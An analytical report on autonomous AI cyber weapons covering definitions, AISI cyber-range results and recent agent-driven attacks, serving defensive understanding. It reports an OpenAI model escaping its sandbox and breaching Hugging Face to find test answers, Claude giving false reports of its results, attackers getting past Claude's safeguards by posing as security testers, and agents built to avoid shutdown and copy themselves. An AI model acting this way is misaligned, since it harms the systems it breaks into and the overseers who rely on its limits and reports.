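# Autonomous cyber weapons built on AI agents: who could build them, how they might be released, and whether they could be stopped

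## What counts as an autonomous cyber weapon

An autonomous cyber weapon is an AI agent that people build or use to attack computer systems and that chooses its own steps without human approval. Malicious programs have spread by themselves since the 1980s, but they followed fixed instructions. A language model connected to the right tools can read what a computer sends back and decide what to try next. By November 2026, Google had announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

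People worry that groups without state backing could build autonomous cyber weapons, that such weapons could escape or spread out of control by accident, and that their autonomy could make them hard to stop. The usual precedent for such an accident is the Morris worm of 1988, although its author released it on purpose and only failed to intend how fast and how widely it spread. People who argue over these claims do not always mean the same thing by "autonomous cyber weapon", and some of their disagreement disappears once the meanings are separated.

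### How a break-in works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets an outsider do what the owner means to forbid. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw. Once a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally publishes a fix, and attackers then target those who are slow to install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Much of the work of attackers relies on flaws that already have fixes. Google's researchers found an AI system named exploit_agent on an exposed server. According to Matthews, it examined published updates, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote attacks for computers that had not installed them.

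Intrusions tend to follow a recognisable order. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use the seven stages set out by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attackers gather information about the target (reconnaissance), prepare an exploit and the program it will carry (weaponisation), and get it to the target, for instance by email (delivery). The exploit runs and gives them initial access, from which they try to gain wider permissions (exploitation). They plant software that stays on the system (installation) and open a command channel, the connection through which an operator instructs software on the compromised computers (command and control). Finally, they steal, alter or destroy what they were targeting (actions on objective).

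Most of these stages have traditionally needed a skilled person making decisions. The old exception is the worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. A classic worm's author makes all the decisions beforehand, and the worm tries the same few attacks on every machine it reaches. Even so, WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that took up a few hundred kilobytes each, did more than $14 billion of damage. Dubber and Lazar point out that neither contained any adaptive logic.

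An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which the model drafts a plan, picks a tool, uses it, evaluates the outcome and decides what to do next, sometimes with a memory of earlier attempts. The agent can repeat this loop dozens of times without human intervention. An ordinary attack script, by contrast, fails when the target is not what its author expected.

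Where the model runs also matters. Many people reach a commercial model through an account, and the company behind it can monitor their requests, refuse them or close the account. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that users can do this on their own or rented machines without sharing any data with the developer. This protects confidentiality but makes misuse harder to monitor.

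### Three properties under one word

"Autonomous" often covers three abilities that have little technical connection to each other: a program can choose its own steps, which the agent loop lets it do; copy itself to other computers; and keep itself running without its operator, by securing the computing power, money or access it needs.

| Example | Chooses its own steps | Copies itself | Keeps itself running without its operator |
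|---|---|---|---|
| Classic worm that lives only in a computer's memory | No | Yes | No: a restart wipes the copy |
| AI agent on a rented model account | Yes | No | No: it stops when the account closes |
| Fixed script that pays its own server bill from a cryptocurrency wallet | No | No | Yes, until the server's owner shuts it down |
| AI worm that sends every decision to one rented account | Yes | Yes | No: all copies lose their model together |

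The AI worm in the last row, which uses a language model to decide how to attack each new computer, is the easiest to misjudge. Its thousand copies share one point of failure, so it is easier to stop than its spread suggests. Copying helps a program survive only if the copies do not all depend on the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly treats replication as one example of a persistence ability, alongside offensive abilities that could keep people from regaining control.

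"Keeping itself running" also comes in degrees, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, have worked these out in the most detail. They sort agents into four levels:

- At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power. Revoking the credentials ends the agent.
- At Level 2 the agent pays its own way. Its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating cost, E[R] ≥ C, where C adds up model use, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It can outlast its sponsor, but it still sits on one host, and whoever runs that host can switch it off however much money it has.
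- At Level 3 it starts new copies on other machines faster than anyone removes them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).
- At Level 4 it also revises its own strategy and code when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues were considering agents that do paid work, and they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. An attacker's agent could steal what it needs instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught in a decoy in the summer of 2026. Its makers designed it to search the internet for other people's unprotected AI models, run on them, and carry out up to 100,000 actions without approval. Closing one account would not stop such an agent, but it would still need a steady supply of owners who leave their models unprotected.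 The decoy never executed the agent's tools, so Symantec has evidence of how it was designed but not that it could keep itself running.

None of the three properties measures skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify these systems, includes the argument that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. They can make the same model wait for permission before each command or let it run unattended, and a weak model running unattended is more autonomous than a strong one that needs approval for each command. The review adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

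### The two main definitions

The more demanding of the two definitions comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, in March 2026. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a summary of that work in Just Security, distinguishes systems that assist a human operator from systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. A HACCA must do the latter against well-defended networks for weeks or months. It therefore needs offensive skills, such as moving through a network unnoticed, and operational skills: setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, obtaining money and computing power, avoiding shutdown, and improving itself as defences change. Csernatoni and Pawlak list nearly the same operational skills and think these are what turn a useful tool into a potentially persistent actor.

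The institute defines the required level of skill using a scale that RAND, an American policy research organisation, devised in 2024 to help AI companies decide how well to guard their model files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale in full. "OC" stands for operational capacity.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
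|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
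| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A HACCA begins at OC3. (The Just Security summary puts the bar at "tens" of hackers and at least a million dollars. The institute's full report uses RAND's own figures, ten people and up to a million.)

The scale is somewhat hard to apply to software. RAND built it to rate attackers' operations by what goes into them. An OC3 gang starts with major attack infrastructure already in place, whereas a HACCA would have to set up its own. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, whose advantage is access rather than hacking skill. Budgets also mean something different when a model does the labour. According to HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* report of October 2026, one hacker used AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies for about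 $5,000 in computing costs. That budget fits OC2, but the number of victims looks like that of a bigger operation, and the researcher who watched it thought the technique amateurish. "OC3-equivalent" therefore has to refer to what an operation achieves, which RAND did not design the scale to measure, and two careful people could disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

The HACCA definition leaves out everything below that line. The captured Symantec agent combined known techniques, and no public evidence places it or exploit_agent at the level of a ten-person gang working for months. An agent with superb hacking skills that relied on its operator's servers would also fall outside the definition, because it would not meet its operational half. The definition suits the institute's question of when AI could stand in for a whole criminal organisation (its rough guess is 2028 to 2030),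 but it is a poor guide to accidents, because a program could cause a serious one without matching a gang's abilities.

In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar used the term "military AI cyber agent" for a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. In their worked example, a state sponsor gives the agent one instruction, to disrupt another country's elections. An "operations module" plans the operation and directs other modules that collect public information, scan networks, look for vulnerabilities, write code and compose deceptive emails. It schedules the attack for eight days before the vote, based on stolen documents that show when the election commission prints its voter rolls. At the time, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they thought its weakest point was autonomous decision-making at the final stage.

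US Army Cyber Command is trying to build an autonomous cyber weapon. Documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describe ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that would navigate an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets there. The documents show a plan and a search for contractors, but not a finished weapon.

Dubber and Lazar set no threshold of skill, so their definition includes much weaker systems than the institute's does. It leaves out criminals. They grant that a non-state actor might one day develop such an agent independently, but much of their argument depends on the word "military". They expect these agents to target electricity, fuel and water because states gain leverage from threatening those services, whereas a gang that wants money has less reason to attack them. Their definition also does not require self-directed replication,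 although they call it the decisive difference between losing control of a cyber agent and losing control of an armed drone. An agent confined to a single server would satisfy the definition, and they describe such an agent as fragile.

A third definition depends partly on who uses the weapon. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) requires that a state authorise the system and that the system then select targets from a set and choose its actions without real-time human approval. It excludes the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, because criminals carried it out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites the same attack as an example of what OC3 attackers can do. Nayak and colleagues also count WannaCry and NotPetya as autonomous cyber weapons, although Dubber and Lazar use both worms to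 illustrate code that does not adapt. A worm hits targets that no human picked one by one, but it does not choose them as an agent does, so a definition that covers both worms and agents does not identify what AI adds.

### Hard cases

A company may use a penetration-testing agent to break into its own systems and find weaknesses to repair. Technically, this agent is no different from an attacker's. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* lists PentAGI among the frameworks that attackers have adopted, and Matthews reports that someone used a tool based on it to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. The difference is whether the system's owner has consented, which the code doesn't show. A definition based on capability alone would therefore count every such tester as a weapon. A definition based on what people build or use the agent for avoids this, but has the awkward result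 that a program can become a weapon without any change to its code.

In the next case, the human only chooses the victims. This is roughly what happened in the $5,000 campaign. HuffPost Greece describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who, from 25 September 2026, sent agents against more than 1,200 websites, using DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. At one large company, the agents found no way in through the main application, so they searched for connected systems and found a public dashboard. They discovered flaws in how it processed data and, after hours of trying, managed to run their own commands. No person directed them to the dashboard. It seems unreasonable to deny that these agents were autonomous just because someone gave them a list of targets. Dubber and Lazar's military agent also starts with a human instruction, and a soldier with orders still makes decisions. Nayak and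 colleagues' definition would also cover these agents if the hacker were a state. Operations in which a human occasionally steps in are harder to classify. Csernatoni and Pawlak put the AI's share at 80 to 90 percent in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but that percentage doesn't show what the human did. If the human's share was mostly setup, the campaign counts as autonomous, but if it included approving the important moves, the AI was acting as a very fast assistant.

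A general-purpose model can also carry out an attack even though nobody built it as a weapon. In July 2026, according to SlashGear, a model that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the exercise. The model was not military, no state had authorised it, and no one had told it to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had set it to work on attack problems. It was therefore somewhat like the contracted tester, except that it broke into systems it had no permission to test. Whether to call it a weapon is partly a matter of preference, but it clearly belongs in any discussion of accidental release, because the intrusion was as real for Hugging Face as a deliberate one would have been.

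### Why "weapon" is a disputed word

According to Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015), the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines a cyber weapon narrowly as a means of warfare capable, by design or intent, of injuring persons or objects. Stealing card numbers or secretly using someone's computer to generate cryptocurrency causes no such injury. The boundary is uncertain even for plainly hostile acts. Nayak and colleagues note that the manual's experts disagreed over whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack.

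Other writers use the word far more broadly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* applies it to software designed to harm a target's computers or the information in them, which includes ransomware.

Spying is the hardest case to classify, because states have long tolerated it in one another while treating attacks as grave. *Easier Said than Done* (2014), a law journal article on reviewing cyber weapons, calls the distinction between espionage and other cyber operations artificial. The access that lets an intruder read a database usually lets the intruder delete it too, and a victim who discovers the intruder cannot tell which was intended. Autonomy makes the distinction even harder to draw, since an agent with a broad goal might not choose between spying and attacking until it is inside the system.

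Whether a cyber tool counts as an autonomous weapon has legal consequences. The 2023 text of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Under that text, ECHOTRIBBLE falls outside the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, even though most people would call an agent that "neutralizes" targets a weapon. An update to the directive is pending. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning even for physical weapons.

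The broad sense is more useful for asking who could build these weapons and whether anyone could stop them. People have caught AI agents committing theft and intrusion, and a definition that required physical injury would leave almost nothing to examine. But the broad sense groups together tools that differ widely in destructive potential. Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*, place these tools on a spectrum from generic ones with little destructive potential to specific ones with a lot. They argue that more destructive tools require much more money, intelligence and time, and have fewer possible targets. If they are right, a group's ability to break into a thousand online shops with agents doesn't show that it could damage a power grid.

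## What AI agents have done in tests and in real attacks

The most systematic evidence of what AI agents can do to a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise measures one skill, but an intruder usually has to chain dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must get through from beginning to end.

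### The ranges, April to December 2026

The first range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

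The model failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places like factories and power plants. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure showed little about its skill with that equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This counts somewhat against Rid and McBurney's view that destructive tools require far more money, intelligence and time than generic ones, because a general-purpose model got through a simulated industrial target without anyone building a special tool for that target. But the range had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network.

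| Reported | Model | Range | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
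| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones could be luck, because the sample is small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate between 26 and 88 percent. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, since the April version never finished that range. The failures are also hard to interpret, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit.

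Anthropic considered Mythos dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, but some sceptics thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but the capability itself looks more solid if two companies reached it within weeks of each other.

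AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder than the earlier ranges. It built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software on the computers. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

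AISI gave the models no login credentials and one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section. To do this, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The models had to do some original security research, whereas a model can sometimes solve a planted puzzle by recognising a familiar type of flaw.

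GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost about $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it was faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

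Twelve successes out of twelve put the true success rate on this network at 78 percent or more, with 95 percent confidence. The 23 successful runs show that both models could reliably beat Zero Energy, but they cover only one network, which is too small a sample to estimate how many others the models could beat.

### From a simulated network to a defended one

AISI intended the models to start outside the network and work their way in, but an error in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise", the security industry's term for a test that begins with the intruder already inside. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do from inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they could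 have got there unaided. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

Other conditions also differed from those of a real attack, and they did not all help the models.

| Condition in the Zero Energy test | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Easier than working through a public account |
| Security software ran, but no person or AI responded to intrusions | Easier |
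| The router error exposed internal services | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it clashed with the simulation software | Easier |
| The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a well-maintained company, but similar to a slow one |
| The models had no internet connection | Harder: they could not look things up or download tools |
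| No human steered the models | Harder |
| There were no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems | Harder |
| There were no cloud services | Unclear: most companies now depend on them |

The lack of defenders is probably the largest gap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked inside the network for 15 hours, and its experiments on live services could well have set off alarms in a company with people monitoring them. The test gave the model no reason to avoid detection. AISI had made the same point about The Last Ones in April, noting that its ranges carried no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. A range without defenders can show that a model is able to find a route to the goal, but not whether it would get there before someone disconnected the computer it was using.

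Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Help Net Security reports the NCSC's conclusion that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh's caution and the NCSC's conclusion can both be right, because many organisations have no one monitoring their networks overnight, and for them a test without defenders is realistic.

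Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, moved closer to real-world conditions than a simulation by testing GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with flaws that no test designer had planted. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy but failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges, so a perfect score on one network shouldn't be read as general mastery.

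Some tests cover many targets instead of one elaborate cyber range. Fudan University's penetration tests of June 2026 covered 19 models and 300 servers. Broad tests like these are more relevant to criminals who will rob anyone, because they can measure the share of servers that an agent breaks into with little effort, which repeated runs on a single range cannot. Tests on a single range are more relevant to spies, who need to get into one particular network, however long it takes. Neither design tests whether an agent could spread from one victim to the next, which researchers study in separate experiments with AI worms.

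### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

The best-known real case predates all of these range results. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases before Anthropic closed the group's accounts.

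The group's members picked the targets and built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to Claude. They got around the model's safeguards partly by presenting the work as legitimate testing by a security company. The agents then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack, using stolen credentials to go deeper, and deciding what data to take.

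Humans set up the operation and approved its important moves. The agents worked autonomously between approvals, sometimes for long stretches, but they did not run the operation. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its claims, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

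In this case, Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and the model's replies, something investigators of ordinary break-ins can almost never do. But it published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own systems, and critics complained that outsiders had to take its account on trust.

### A six-hour theft and a discarded key

By the spring of 2026, agents were doing long stretches of criminal work without the same approvals. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an intrusion that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in the second quarter. The attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents. Using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and carried out the theft of thousands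 of other people's credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and changed the internet addresses they worked from. Because the traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses, it looked less suspicious than traffic from a criminal's server would have.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, and the attacker then offers to sell the key. In JadePuffer, a ransomware case that the cloud security company Sysdig reported in July 2026, the key was thrown away, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying.

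That hurts an extortionist's business, because ransomware gangs depend on a reputation for returning data. A victim who expects nothing in return has no reason to pay. Storing a working key for each victim, somewhere the victim can't reach it, is harder than encrypting the files. It is also administrative work that adds nothing to the visible damage, so an agent can skip it and still appear to have finished. An experienced criminal would probably have checked that the keys were saved. Having no person do so may have made the attack less profitable, and it made the attack worse for the victim.

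Losing the key also made the attack destructive, whether or not the operator intended that. NotPetya, the 2017 worm, displayed a ransom demand, but its design made recovery impossible, so most analysts concluded that its makers had wanted destruction. That inference is much weaker with an AI agent. A missing key could mean that the operator wanted to destroy the data, or that the operator wanted money and the agent did the job badly. Either way, the victim can recover the data only from a backup that the attacker did not reach.

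### exploit_agent

A system named exploit_agent is the strongest public evidence that software can now carry out the first break-in without a person. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described it on November 16, 2026, in a report whose title says agentic activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The system used several commercial models and others that ran locally. It derived exploits from published updates and launched them by itself.

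Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that, besides the agent, the exposed server held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, including removing hidden access tools that rival attackers had left on the same websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian. One of them labelled the keys to the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the operation as a trial. The victims' data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

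NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were, name the operator, or explicitly establish that any of the data was stolen using an exploit the system wrote. The operator could have stolen the data by other means and kept it on the same machine. Google's claim that the system wrote and launched attacks without a person is reasonable to believe, but how often those attacks worked is unknown, and that matters at least as much for judging the danger.

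### Who did what

The division of labour varies more between these cases than the word "autonomous" suggests.

| | State-linked campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Six-hour credential theft, spring 2026 | exploit_agent, reported November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of victim | People picked about 30 organisations | The attacker ordered a mass campaign, and agents ran the scanning | The operator seems to have favoured certain kinds of French website |
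| Infrastructure | People built the framework and obtained the Claude accounts | The attacker took over a company's cloud systems | The operator set up the server and the access to models |
| First access | Agents found and tested weaknesses after a person approved the attack | The attacker was in the cloud systems before deploying the agents | The system wrote exploits and launched them |
| Later steps | Agents collected passwords and sorted data, and people approved the main moves | Agents fixed faults and changed addresses without help | Scripts for later steps lay on the server |

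In all three cases, people supplied the infrastructure and the purpose. None of the systems obtained its own servers or paid for its own operation, so none comes close to meeting the operational half of the HACCA definition. People's role in choosing victims varied more. The spies picked specific targets by name, while someone who orders a mass campaign only sets the criteria software uses to find victims.

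The largest change from 2025 to 2026 is in the human approvals, and it matters more than a rise from 90 to 100 percent in the agents' share of the work might suggest. If people's work takes up 10 to 20 percent of an operation's time, the operation could run at most five to ten times faster, even if the agents finished their part instantly. (This is an illustration, since Anthropic's percentages did not measure time.) The same people also limit how many operations can run at once. Without approvals, the limits are computing power, access to models and the supply of weak targets.

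### Why several cases are each "the first"

Anthropic presented its case, in which people kept the main decisions, as the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI help. In November, Google described exploit_agent as the first time it had seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop. These claims are compatible because the first concerns a whole campaign, the second a type of flaw, and the third two stages of an attack.

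TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* makes a wider claim than Google did. Google did not show that exploit_agent carried an attack through from the first break-in to the theft of data or some other aim. Google evidently thinks that step is still to come, since the same November report predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google also announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, which is consistent with the prediction only if "autonomous" refers to one stage of an attack in the announcement and to the whole operation in the prediction.

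A "first" is also only the first case that somebody noticed. Help Net Security reported that, as late as September 2026, Google had not yet observed fully autonomous pipelines in use against real targets. Two months later, Google had found all or most of one because an operator had left a server open to the internet. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude but very little of what they do with models on their own machines. A careful operator with a locally run model might not appear in either company's reports, so the practice may have begun before the dates of these firsts.

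### Old techniques at a new speed

Sceptics usually reply to these reports that the attacks themselves are ordinary, and many of the people raising the alarm agree. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Hindustan Times that attackers mostly don't use groundbreaking methods and still go after known, unfixed problems. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has said that the weaknesses in the wave of agent-driven attacks on British organisations since September 2026 were not new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

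The agents are also easy to notice. Many attackers use free frameworks that security professionals can download too, especially ARTEX, the subject of an FBI alert from November 13, 2026. Google's researchers found that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", generating a lot of traffic and leaving recognisable traces in their code. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders on countering it and similar frameworks. Much of the attack code that AI produces also doesn't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security staff still had to check each one.

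The main worry is about speed and scale rather than novelty, because an old technique does more damage when attackers use it sooner. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix every ten days, an attacker who needs 20 days to turn the fix into an exploit will find a quarter of the original number still vulnerable. An attacker who needs one day will find about 93 percent still vulnerable, nearly four times as many, with the same exploit. Real patching is less regular, but faster attackers still find more vulnerable computers. In August 2026, attackers began using two flaws in PaperCut, a widely used print-management system. The monitoring company GreyNoise observed a campaign that started four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations, and TechRadar reports that the attacker went from a first foothold to full administrative control within minutes.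 The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

Being conspicuous matters less to some attackers than to others. A spy who wants to stay in one ministry's network for a year has to avoid notice, but a thief who attacks a thousand websites can fail at 950 of them and still have 50 victims, provided that the 950 don't warn the rest quickly enough. Shared detection rules spread those warnings faster, so they are more useful against this kind of campaign than against a patient intruder. Google forecasts that AI attack tools will also become stealthier, and there is no obvious reason why models that can already do original research on a hardened network could not learn to operate quietly.

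It is harder to say how much of the recent rise in attacks is due to AI. Google counted an average of 11 zero-day exploits a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, though August 2026 was exceptional, with 22. The count would also rise if defenders were using AI to find more flaws, or if investigators had become better at noticing attacks. GreyNoise judged only that the PaperCut attacker likely used AI. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on November 30 that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the investigation was still under way and the government had not named a tool. Cases in which someone saw the agent's instructions or its server are stronger evidence than those in which the main clue is the speed of the attack.

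AI agents have still shown far more skill in tests than in real attacks. On Zero Energy, models found new ways through a network whose builders had tried to leave none, while the frameworks caught in use mostly exploit simple, known flaws. This is partly because the companies behind the strongest models monitor their use and try to block attacks, so few criminals can use them as AISI did. It is also because criminals have had little need to. An attacker who can get into hundreds of organisations through flaws that already have fixes has no reason to pay for an agent to look for new ones until those easier victims run out.

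## Whether a group without a state behind it could build one

The AI agents with the best test results ran at a government institute with their safeguards off. A criminal gang or a student works under very different conditions. The argument that such people could build an autonomous cyber weapon anyway has five premises:

1. AI models exist that are capable enough to carry out an attack by themselves.
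2. A group without a state behind it can get one.
3. The software that turns a model into an attacking agent is within the group's reach.
4. The group can pay for the computing and hide it.
5. Some such group would want a weapon that acts on its own.

All five conditions have to hold for the same group. A gang that has the money but sees no use for autonomy won't build the weapon, and neither will an eager hobbyist who can't afford the computing.

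The premises also hold more easily for a crude autonomous attacker than for a HACCA. The crude attacker finds its own way into poorly defended systems, and a person gives it new targets or restarts it when it gets stuck. A HACCA has to sustain a whole campaign against well-defended networks without that help.

### Capable models exist

A group without a state behind it can already build a crude autonomous attacker, even with models that aren't very good. ARTEX, the free attack framework that the FBI warned about in November, stores the operator's instructions and the agents' messages in a database. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX servers whose databases were open to the internet. Most of the operators used Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. Agents running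 on these models got into databases, obtained passwords for cloud services and ran their own commands on other people's servers.

One operator directed two ARTEX systems at ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially, hoping to steal the certificates developers use to sign apps. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that the operation ran from 14 to 29 October and that the operator mostly asked for progress updates. The agents obtained more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but when they checked which were still valid, only three were usable. In another campaign, agents spent about five days on 13 websites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games and collected more than 190,000 sets of login details. A sample suggested that about 6,000 of them still worked.

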